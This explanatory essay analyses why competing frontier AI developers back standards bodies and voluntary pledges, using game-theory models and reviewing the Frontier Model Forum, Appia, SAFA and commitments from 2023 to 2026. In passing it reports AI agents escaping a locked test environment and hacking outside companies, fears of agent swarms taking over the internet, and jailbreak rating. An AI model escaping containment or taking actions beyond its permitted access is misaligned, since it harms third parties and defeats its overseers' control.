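# Why Rival AI Companies Back Common Standards Bodies for Frontier AI, and What Makes Such Bodies Last

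## Why rival AI developers might want common rules

On 15 September 2026 OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body for the AI industry. The three compete directly, offering similar models (GPT, Claude and Gemini) to similar customers. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July had called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that private talks were under way by 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly asked AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. By the end of the month the project had a tentative name, the Standards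 Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and its founders hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

A standards body writes common rules or tests for an industry, whether or not it can enforce them. The rules discussed here concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and frontier developers, the handful of companies that build them. Most proposals centre on pre-release testing, which means checking a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as skill at cyberattacks or a tendency to deceive, before the public can use it.

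Testing takes time and money, and a company that holds a model back gives its competitors a chance to get ahead. So it is a little odd that the companies with the most to lose from delay are asking for more testing. Stockbrokers, nuclear plant operators and chemical makers did something similar decades earlier when they built their own industry bodies.

### Who writes, who checks, who punishes

People in this debate use "standards", "self-regulation" and "oversight" so loosely that it is easy to miss large differences in power between the arrangements they describe. Five kinds come up repeatedly.

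| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge, or voluntary commitment | The companies that make the promise | Usually the companies themselves | Nobody with legal power |
| Technical standard | A committee of experts | The user, or an external auditor | Nobody, unless a law or contract demands compliance |
| Forum | The members, if they write any | The members, informally | Nobody, beyond loss of membership |
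| Self-regulatory organisation | A private body, usually with members' money | The body's own examiners | The body, through fines or expulsion |
| Public regulator | A legislature and a government agency | Government inspectors | The agency and the courts |

An external auditor is an outside organisation that checks whether a developer meets a standard or keeps its own promises. One example of a forum is the Frontier Model Forum. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) described it as a nonprofit that the three companies founded with Microsoft in 2023 and now use to share information about attempts to copy their models. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. It works under the Securities and Exchange Commission, which serves as its government backstop, meaning a public authority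 that can step in with binding rules or penalties when self-regulation fails.

The planners of SAFA modeled it on FINRA. They have not set out its enforcement powers, as *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) points out, so its place in the table is still undecided. Without such powers, a body of this kind is closer to a committee that publishes standards.

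### A race between two companies

A small example from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes it easier to see why punishment matters so much. Two companies of equal strength are about to release new models. Each must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to test thoroughly or to skip the tests and ship early. If both test, each gets a payoff of 3, in whatever mixture of profit and safety the companies care about. A company that skips while its rival tests reaches the market first and gets 4, while the rival, late and out of pocket, gets 1. If both skip, neither gains a lead, both run the risks, and each gets 2. From one company's side:

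| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 3 | 1 |
| Company skips | 4 | 2 |

Each company does better by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. If the rival tests, a company gets 4 by skipping and 3 by testing; if the rival skips, it gets 2 by skipping and 1 by testing. Both companies therefore skip and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had tested. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma, after a story of two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but who both end up worse off than if they had both kept quiet. A company that skips while the other tests is called a free rider because it benefits from its rival's restraint without taking on its share of the burden.

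*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applied this reasoning to AI, arguing that competition gives companies an incentive to invest less in responsible development than they otherwise would. By the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. They made the same argument, writing that no laboratory could slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared their position to the game above.

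A penalty can change the result. Skipping is worth exactly 1 more than testing, whatever the rival does. If *p* is the chance that someone detects a company that skipped, and *F* is the penalty it then pays, skipping costs *p* × *F* on average, and testing becomes the better choice when

*p* × *F* > 1.

With a penalty of 2, the chance of detection must exceed one half. If inspectors catch only one offender in ten, the penalty must exceed 10, which is ten times what the offender gained.

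Both numbers are hard to raise in practice. Inspectors can walk through an aircraft factory or a uranium enrichment plant, but outsiders can see little of how developers train frontier models inside data centres, a difficulty that SiliconANGLE (2026) raised about Altman's proposal for an international forum. As for the penalty, *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, as saying that some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than complying. In the terms of the example, *F* is too small for those firms, and even perfect detection would not make them comply.

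Because companies release models repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can sometimes replace a fine. Suppose each company tests its models as long as the other does, and stops testing forever after the first breach. A company that skips testing first gains 1 now and loses 1 on every later release, so it does better by testing if it values each release at least half as much as the one before. But a rival can only retaliate against a breach it can detect, and the threat is weaker against a company that expects one breakthrough to settle the race, because that company has little future business to protect.

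The example also assumes that both companies would rather both test than both skip testing, which might not be true. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players get 2 points each in a round if both choose the unsafe option, but only 1 each if both choose the safe one. Choosing safety can still be better, but only because unsafe choices build up a risk of losing everything at the end. Over a whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Always being unsafe therefore gives the higher expected score if the risk of disaster is below about 13%. With these payoffs, two developers who both thought the risk was lower than that would have no safety reason to want common rules.

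### When one company's accident hurts both

Now suppose a serious accident at either company would also damage the other. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had been its own, and acknowledged that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

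In the example, neither company can be free of such accidents unless both test. If that freedom is worth 2, the payoff from joint testing rises from 3 to 5, and the other three payoffs stay the same.

With that one change, skipping is no longer always the better choice. If the rival tests, a company now gets 5 by testing and 4 by skipping, so it tests. If the rival skips, the company gets 1 by testing and 2 by skipping, so it skips too. The outcome is stable if both test or both skip, because neither company then gains by changing course alone. Which outcome they reach depends on what each expects of the other. Let *q* be the chance that the rival tests. Testing is worth 5*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*, and skipping is worth 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 2*q*. Testing is worth more when *q* is above one half, so a company will test, even without the threat of a fine, if it thinks its rival is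 more than 50% likely to test.

This second kind of game is called a Stag Hunt, after hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of AI safety scenarios in game form, matches races for capability to the Prisoner's Dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the Stag Hunt. That seems a sensible first guess. A rule about reporting accidents reduces a company's lead only a little, while a rule about slowing down reduces it a lot, so the same companies may be in a Stag Hunt over one clause of an agreement and a Prisoner's Dilemma over another.

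The 50% figure depends on the chosen payoffs. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) used a Stag Hunt in which joint cooperation gives each player 4, a lone cooperator gets nothing, a lone defector gets 3 and joint defection gives each player 2. With those payoffs, a player needs to be more than two-thirds sure that the other will cooperate. The required confidence also rises with the number of players, so several frontier developers need more mutual trust than two do. In the four-player version in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), everyone gets 10 if all four hunt the stag, a stag hunter gets nothing if even one player defects, and a defector gets 3 regardless. With a single partner, 30% confidence would be enough, but with three partners who decide independently, a player must think each of them about 67% likely to cooperate.

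### What a statement of support is worth

Cheap talk is communication that binds nobody and doesn't change anyone's payoffs. It is useless in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A company that plans to skip testing wants its rival to test, because it then gets 4 instead of 2, so it has reason to announce its support for testing. Even if the rival believes the announcement, it still does better by skipping.

In the Stag Hunt, the same announcement can change the outcome. If it raises the rival's estimate of the chance that the company will test from 40% to 60%, the rival switches from skipping to testing, and the company then does best by keeping its word. But a company that intends to skip also prefers a rival that tests, for a payoff of 4 rather than 2, so it would make the same announcement as a sincere company. Talk can therefore help two companies that already partly trust each other, although it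 gives a suspicious rival little evidence of what the company will do.

A costly signal is harder to fake because a company without the intent it shows would lose too much by sending it. If both companies skip testing, each gets 2. If one visibly gives up something worth 2.5, and this persuades the other to test, the first company ends with 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 by testing as well, but only 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 by skipping. The sacrifice therefore improves on the original 2 only for a company that means to test, and its rival can work that out. This fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a company still does better by skipping after making the sacrifice. There, a sacrifice helps only if it also makes cheating easier to catch or less rewarding.

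Anthropic offers examples of both sorts. In September, Amodei committed the company, without waiting for others, to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. That access raises the chance of detection and is much more uncomfortable for a company with something to hide. Amodei also wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders cannot easily estimate what those sacrifices cost. Amodei also described a benefit Anthropic gets in return. Recruits tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and those companies then take more interest in it. This may spread good practice effectively, but a sacrifice that attracts talent costs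 a company less than it appears to, so it is weaker evidence of its intent.

### Six motives, one statement

Several motives could lead a company to call for common rules, and one executive can hold all of them. The most obvious is concern about safety. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one in the Hugging Face incident could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Another is the industry's shared reputation. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, argued that a technical lead will matter little if people do not trust AI enough to adopt it, and a scandal at any one company can damage that trust. Common rules would also let a company slow down without losing its position to a competitor.

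Companies may also want government to act more predictably. In June 2026 an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure to follow. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Companies might also hope to avoid stricter laws, since a working private body weakens the case for a public agency. Kahn reported that David Sacks, a former Trump administration official who has generally opposed technology regulation, preferred an industry body to direct government regulation of frontier AI.

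The least flattering motive is to raise rivals' costs. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts needed for a complex certification process, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. This leads to fears of regulatory capture, in which rules or a regulator come to serve the companies being regulated. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

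These motives are hard to tell apart in Lehane's post. He asks Congress for mandatory national requirements, which a company might want because it fears accidents or because it is tired of improvised orders. He also promises to build industry standards "with or without government support" as a complement to binding law, but a company hoping to make that law milder could promise the same. The requirements would cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories and spare startups, which is some evidence against a motive of raising rivals' costs. However, a challenger that grew to the frontier would face the full cost just as it began to threaten the incumbents. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and prospective shareholders may have their own reasons to like trust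 and predictable rules.

Amodei's call for a slower pace is open to the same doubt. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leader can be sincerely frightened and still gain from a rule that preserves the current ranking. A statement reveals a company's motive only if a company with a different motive would have said something else, and here a company with any of the six motives would say much the same thing.

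Conduct is better evidence, and it can be judged by asking three questions about any pledge, forum or standards body. What did the supporters give up? A company that promises to do what it was already doing gives up nothing, and its rivals learn nothing from the promise. Who can check that they comply? This is the *p* of the example, and it depends on whether the checker has access inside the company and whether the company controls what the checker may publish. What happens to a company that leaves or never joins? For a member that breaks the rules, the penalty *F* may be a fine, but a company outside the body escapes it unless a government, an insurer or its customers make membership worth having. If companies outside the body do well, members have a reason to leave, and each departure makes the remaining members less confident that their rivals will test as they do.

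## The Frontier Model Forum and the Appia Foundation

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already belonged to a joint safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, for three years when they began planning SAFA. They announced the Forum with Microsoft in July 2023. The four companies promised to identify good safety practices, support research, build a public library of tests and set up trusted ways of sharing information about risks. They did not give the Forum any power over a member's models.

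The Frontier Model Forum at first defined a frontier model as one that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, this excluded every model already on the market. On its *Our mission* page, the Forum now defines the term more practically as a general-purpose model that outperforms, on common benchmarks or tests of high-risk abilities, every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. It chose this broad definition so that companies slightly behind the leader could take part.

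Amazon and Meta joined within about a year, bringing the membership to six. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, an applicant must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale. It must also publicly acknowledge that such models carry risks, publish its guidelines for handling them, support outside evaluations and commit to at least three years of funding. The most demanding condition is that the applicant's safety reviews must be able to delay or stop a release. A company could meet this condition with a written procedure that has never delayed or stopped one, and the page doesn't mention later inspections or a process for expelling members.

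### Money, staff and publications

The Forum is small. Its first tax return, republished on the nonprofit-filings site Siviq, shows $2 million in membership dues for the year to June 2024. It spent about $1 million that year, including $202,000 on lawyers, half of what it spent on staff. The Forum hired its executive director, Chris Meserole, in October 2023 and its first other employee the following March. Revenue in the next fiscal year was $3 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). If the four founders paid for the first year and all six members for the second, both totals come to $500,000 per member. That is trivial for companies of this size, so the dues are a weak signal of commitment.

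Each voting member of the Forum appoints one director. The six directors listed in the annual report all work for member companies, most of them in policy or public affairs. The founders planned an advisory board of people from different backgrounds, but the Forum's description of its current governance includes only the executive director and the board of company representatives.

The AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research programme, got its money from the Forum's four founders and from philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grant supported a set of 322 questions that tests whether a model can give expert-level help with virology experiments. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, ran the fund at first. The Forum took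 over after the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

The Forum's technical reports explain how to run a frontier safety framework, which is a developer's written plan for deciding which abilities are too dangerous and what to do if a model has them. The reports cover capability tests, risk thresholds, safeguards and third-party assessments. They are useful to a company that wants to do this work well, but a company can agree with the report on third-party assessments without commissioning an assessment.

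The Forum's latest product has the same limit. It helps companies agree on how serious a flaw is but does not require them to fix it. In November 2026 the Forum published the *FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are repeatable techniques for getting a model past its safeguards. Assessors score how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, and how easy it is to use and to find. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) likens the framework to CVSS, the scale that security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors give similar scores, and is taking public comments until 21 December. Staff from all five member companies other than Meta endorsed the framework in the announcement.

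After three years of shared guidance, the members' safeguards still differed in strength. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. It reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the safeguards of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, while those of Google's did not.

### How members share what they find

The Forum's most distinctive work is private information-sharing among its members. In March 2025, 20 months after the Forum was founded, all of them signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from frontier models. They had spent the previous year working out with their lawyers what they could safely tell one another, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Before that, the Forum had tried smaller steps, such as alerting researchers at other companies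 when Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

Suppose a researcher at one member company finds a prompt that gets its model to help with a cyberattack, and suspects that it would also work on rival models. The company first checks whether the agreement covers the finding. The agreement covers three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks like this one or corrupted training data; threats, such as the methods of a group trying to break into a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help build biological weapons.

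The company then decides whether to share it, since the agreement is voluntary. If it does, the information goes to other members through a confidential channel, with legal safeguards for intellectual property and rules meant to keep the exchange within antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. Members that receive it may use it only for purposes on an agreed list, which does not include making a product more capable. They can run the prompt against their own models, train those models to refuse it, improve their monitoring or prepare for an incident.

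That restriction matters most for the third kind of information. A warning that an unreleased model has become good at finding software flaws is useful for safety, but competitors also learn from it what is coming. A company is more likely to give the warning if the recipients have promised to use it only for safety.

In a February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum reported that members had used the channel to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They also used the material to write guidance on requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. In May the Forum added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. It gave no numbers, and the agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much a particular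 member shares.

A member could therefore free-ride inside the channel. In a group of six, the others would notice a company that never contributed and could hold back in turn. It would be much harder to catch a company that shares routine findings but withholds embarrassing ones, because the others don't know what is missing.

Companies outside the Forum do not receive these warnings through it. Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, noted that SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, is not a member, and neither is any startup. The Forum plans to try sharing warnings with other frontier developers. Until it does, a warning about a jailbreak that works on every major model could reach the developers of only some of them.

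### Cooperation against copying

The sharing that Bloomberg reported in April 2026 concerned a threat to the members' business as well as to safety. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on a strong "teacher" model's answers to a large number of prompts. Companies often do this with their own models. It becomes adversarial distillation when an outsider does it on a large scale against the terms of service of the teacher's developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google suspected Chinese developers of doing this and were using the Forum to pool information that might help detect the attempts. If a copier collects answers from several companies' models, each company sees only part of the pattern.

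US officials have estimated that unauthorised copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars in lost profits every year, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026). Meserole argued to a House subcommittee in June that copying also creates a safety risk (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). A model distilled from another acquires many of its abilities without its safeguards, and if the developer then releases it openly, anyone can misuse it.

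All three companies complained publicly about distillation in February 2026, and Bloomberg reported their cooperation on 6 April, less than two months later. The general sharing agreement had taken 20 months. This difference in speed is weak evidence that profit moved the companies when safety had not, because by 2026 the Forum's channel already existed and the lawyers had done much of their work.

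What each company stood to lose is better evidence. When OpenAI gives Google a clue about a company copying models through distillation, OpenAI loses no ground to Google, and both gain if the copying fails. The company harmed most is outside the group. Pre-release testing is different because a company that delays a model may lose customers to the rivals it is cooperating with. The distillation case shows that these companies can cooperate when their commercial interests coincide. It is much weaker evidence of whether they would accept a rule that hurt their own business and helped another member's.

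Even this easy kind of cooperation was incomplete. Just Security said fear of antitrust law had prevented a coordinated response to distillation, which seems at odds with Bloomberg's account of rivals joining forces. The two may be describing different things, since passing on signs of an attack is a much smaller step than agreeing to block the same customers. Meserole told the subcommittee in June that companies still needed clearer guidance on what they could share, and that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

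### The Appia Foundation and criteria an assessor can check

The Forum advises companies that build frontier models. The Appia Foundation has a different audience, including businesses that buy those models and put them into products. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open-source software, announced Appia on 17 June 2026. It hosts Appia through its Joint Development Foundation, which helps companies write technical specifications together.

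Appia began with 13 members. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the chip designer Arm supply models, platforms or computing technology. Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric and Siemens use AI in their own industries. Nemko and Naaia help assess AI systems, and Armilla AI insures them. Half of the Forum's members (Anthropic, Amazon and Meta) were not among Appia's initial members.

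Appia addresses the problem that a broad standard can be impossible to fail. Suppose a standard tells developers to "assess foreseeable misuse before release". One company spends a month having experts attack its model, and another has an employee try a few prompts. Both can say they complied, and an assessor who has only that sentence to go on cannot easily contradict either.

A specification fills in what the standard leaves open. Appia plans to write its specifications in two layers. The first, Requirements and Guidance, covers what a company has to do. In the imagined case, it might require the developer to test the version it intends to release, with the tools customers will have, against a stated list of misuses. The second, Assessment Enablement, covers how an assessor checks that the company has done it. It might specify which records to request, how many tests to repeat and how far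 the new results can differ from the developer's before the developer fails. Under these rules, a developer whose employee just tried a few prompts would fail, and the assessor could cite the requirement it missed.

These clauses are invented, because Appia's members are still drafting the real ones. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* gives some idea of how detailed clauses for frontier models would need to be. OpenAI wants evaluators to disclose which system they tested, what tools it could use, how they tried to bring out its abilities, what resources they had and how they checked their results. Any of these can change the findings. A model that fails to break into a computer in ten minutes might succeed in ten hours, so a report that omits the time limit is hard to interpret.

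The specifications will be modular, so each company has to satisfy only the parts that apply to its role. For example, if a bank builds a loan-screening assistant on a model it bought, the model's developer shows that the model meets the criteria. The bank relies on that evidence and tests only what it added, such as its own data and how its staff use the results. Appia calls this evidence pass-through. It saves the bank from repeating expensive work, which helps explain why industrial companies joined. It could also falsely reassure the bank if the bank connects the model to tools the developer never tested, because the developer's evidence covers little of the new risk. How well pass-through works will depend largely on how carefully the members define where one company's responsibility ends.

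Those members write the specifications in working groups. General members help set the direction of all the work, while contributing members join particular projects. Nemko Digital, which belongs to one of the assessors, has pointed out that joining early is a chance to shape the criteria. Developers would like tests that their models pass, while assessors would like tests that customers pay for. Because these interests differ, the criteria may be less biased than if developers wrote them alone. But nobody in the founding group represents the borrower whom the bank's assistant turns down. Appia says it will add an advisory board with members from academia, government and civil society.

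In its FAQ, the Appia Foundation describes conformity with its specifications as "a technical result, not a legal status". It claims no regulatory authority and has left open whether it will run its own certification scheme. Its influence would have to come from people who want evidence of conformity. A customer might put the criteria in a contract, or an insurer might charge more for a system that nobody has assessed. Armilla AI said it joined because shared criteria would help insurers price AI risk.

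The specifications will also be free to use, so a company can follow them without joining. A developer that stays out gives up its say over the wording, but any pressure to comply that develops would apply to it as well as to members. This is an advantage over a club whose rules bind only its members.

### An open committee for frontier risks

The day before Appia's launch, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) publicised a third effort, which was open to outsiders from the start. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people from industry, government, academia and civil society to help write a framework for managing risks particular to frontier AI, including cyberattacks and biological threats. The framework is a project of the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), which ANSI accredits to develop standards.

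The Appia Foundation works by consensus. A university researcher who thinks a proposed risk threshold is too lax can argue the point inside the committee, whereas the Forum's board has no seat for an outside critic. But reaching consensus takes time in a field where models change every few months, and the easiest wording to agree on may be vague enough for everyone to interpret as they like. Open participation also favours organisations that can pay staff to attend meetings, so the large developers may still have the most influence.

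The Forum supports the project. Meserole endorsed it in ANSI's announcement and was due to moderate a session on it in July with speakers from Microsoft, a government standards agency and the University of California, Berkeley. Practices that companies work out in the Forum could become a standard at INCITS, and Appia could turn that standard into criteria for an assessor. A developer could still decline to give the assessor access.

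### Why the developers wanted another body

The companies planning SAFA had this gap in mind. Stan reported that SAFA would set standards for pre-release testing, for reporting safety incidents and for certifying outside auditors, which goes beyond sharing advice. The Forum's current design would suit this work badly because its directors work for the companies it would have to judge, its budget is a few million dollars, and at least one important developer is not a member.

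The Forum distinguishes its own work from incident reporting. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines information sharing as a continuing exchange in which everyone both gives and receives information. In incident reporting, a company formally notifies a government body or other authority, without a similar exchange in return, after an event serious enough to meet a set definition, usually because a law or an agreement requires it. By these definitions, the Forum runs an information exchange, and another body would have to receive incident reports.

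Events in 2026 made that second job look more urgent. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cited the Hugging Face incident as a reason for stronger safety and cybersecurity standards across the industry. OpenAI had helped found the Forum and signed its sharing agreement, yet its agents still got out of their test environment. The Forum had no power to stop this, but the incident shows how little a company's membership tells outsiders about its internal controls. Microsoft, another founder of the Forum and a member of Appia, went further in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), calling for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before their release.

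A less flattering explanation for the growing number of bodies is that companies give up little by joining one. When OpenAI helped to found Appia, it listed eight other standards groups and processes it already took part in, including the Forum. A company can belong to all of them and still decide alone when to release a model. Joining another is evidence of commitment only if the new body can do something the company would dislike.

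The best defence of the Forum is that such a power might ruin its information sharing, which it does well. The Forum argues that sharing depends on trust and quickly loses its value if companies fear that what they disclose will lead to a penalty, help a competitor or expose them to a lawsuit. If joining a sharing group triggers a duty to report to a regulator, companies will sensibly disclose less.

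Penalties that deter companies from skipping tests can also deter them from disclosing flaws. Suppose a company finds a flaw in its own safeguards, and disclosing it to the other members would bring help and goodwill worth 1 unit. If the group could also punish members, and disclosure carried a 20% chance of a 10-unit penalty, the expected penalty would be 2 units, more than the benefit of disclosing. The company would do better to fix the flaw quietly or leave it alone, and its rivals would not learn that their models might have the same weakness.

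This argument is strongest for near misses, which harm nobody but show how a serious failure might happen. Outsiders would rarely discover them, so learning from them depends on companies volunteering what they know. The argument is weaker for accidents that harm people outside the company, because victims and the public have a claim to know about them even if disclosure makes later exchanges between engineers more awkward. The Forum makes a similar distinction, recommending voluntary channels for lower-severity events and formal reports for those that cross a threshold.

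The defence also does not rule out policing by someone else. Meserole urged Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of creating entirely new ones, which is reasonable advice about sharing information, but auditing is a different job. The Forum could keep its private exchange while a separate organisation tested models and punished violations. The two would need a firm rule about what information passes between them. Members would stop talking if everything they told the Forum reached the enforcer, but the rule would also have to prevent companies from shielding a serious incident from the enforcer by telling the Forum first.

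## Shared pledges and codes, 2023 to 2026

Frontier developers have also made joint promises without setting up an organisation to maintain them. They made the first in July 2023, the same month four of them announced the Frontier Model Forum, and they helped draft the latest set, published on 4 December 2026. Governments, and most recently a king, publicised these promises but usually attached no penalties. The exception is the European Union's code of practice, which a binding law backs.

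### Eight promises at the White House

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight promises that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made on 21 July 2023. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They also promised to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and to make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. The other four promises were to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, publish what their models can and cannot do, study AI's risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

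Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined the White House's voluntary AI commitments in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16 companies. The companies said they would start immediately, so there was no deadline, and the White House did not assign anyone to check whether they complied.

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) calls the promises "an important bridge to government action", and the companies intended to keep them until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The government then acted through an executive order on AI, but a later administration rescinded it, and the promises have outlasted it.

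The July 2023 version of the White House voluntary commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any already on the market, so a company could have released a model as powerful as GPT-4 without any of the commitments applying. The September version covered models more powerful overall than the same company's previous best, so it could also apply to smaller developers.

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* relayed a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the institute pre-release access. The institute had staff ready to test the models, but it couldn't compel companies to provide them.

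### What the companies could show

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had made public by the end of 2024. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded as in the original text. For example, they split the promise to study risks to society into four indicators: empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy and protecting children. Two scorers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 pairs, about 76%, and the whole group settled the rest by discussion.

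The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports fit only the lower figure.) Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insider threats. A zero meant only that the scorers had found no adequate public evidence. A company that scored zero may still have guarded its models, since sensible companies keep some of their security arrangements secret. Of the eight promises, only the one on public reporting obliged the companies to publish anything.

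The method could also be too generous. Wang and colleagues used only the companies' own publications, so a company could earn a point with an exaggerated claim and keep it despite damaging news reports. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its work with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They had little choice, because the promise does not specify what protecting children requires.

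Companies scored highest, 92% on average, on the promise to mark AI-generated images and sound. Half of them made no models that produce either, and all of those got full credit. The promise was worth four of the 30 points, so these companies got 13% of the total without doing anything. Reporting what a model can do is hard to distinguish from advertising, and every company got the point for that too.

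The indicators on information sharing reveal more about who could check on the companies. All 16 got a point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium under the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department unit since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Joining required little of them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing private information with the government, and they earned it by making a larger commitment, agreeing to let the institute test their models directly.

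The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74% against 41% for the other companies. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspected that the first group's business practices already suited the promises better. If so, the leading companies gave up little by signing. But the study has no scores from before July 2023, so it cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did.

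Wang and colleagues suggested that companies publish a report on what they had done to keep a promise, perhaps six months after making it. Another group of governments had already tried something similar.

### A promise with a due date

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also had 16 original signatories, but they came from more countries. The American signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The total later reached 20, including Nvidia, according to the Longterm Wiki.

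Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds, which are levels of risk the company would consider intolerable unless it could reduce them. It also had to explain how the company would monitor how close its models were to those thresholds, what safeguards it would use, and what it would do if a model crossed a threshold anyway. For example, a company might decide that a model crosses a threshold if it can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The company would then test for that ability, add safeguards if the model had it, and test whether the safeguards worked. If no safeguard could bring the risk back below the threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

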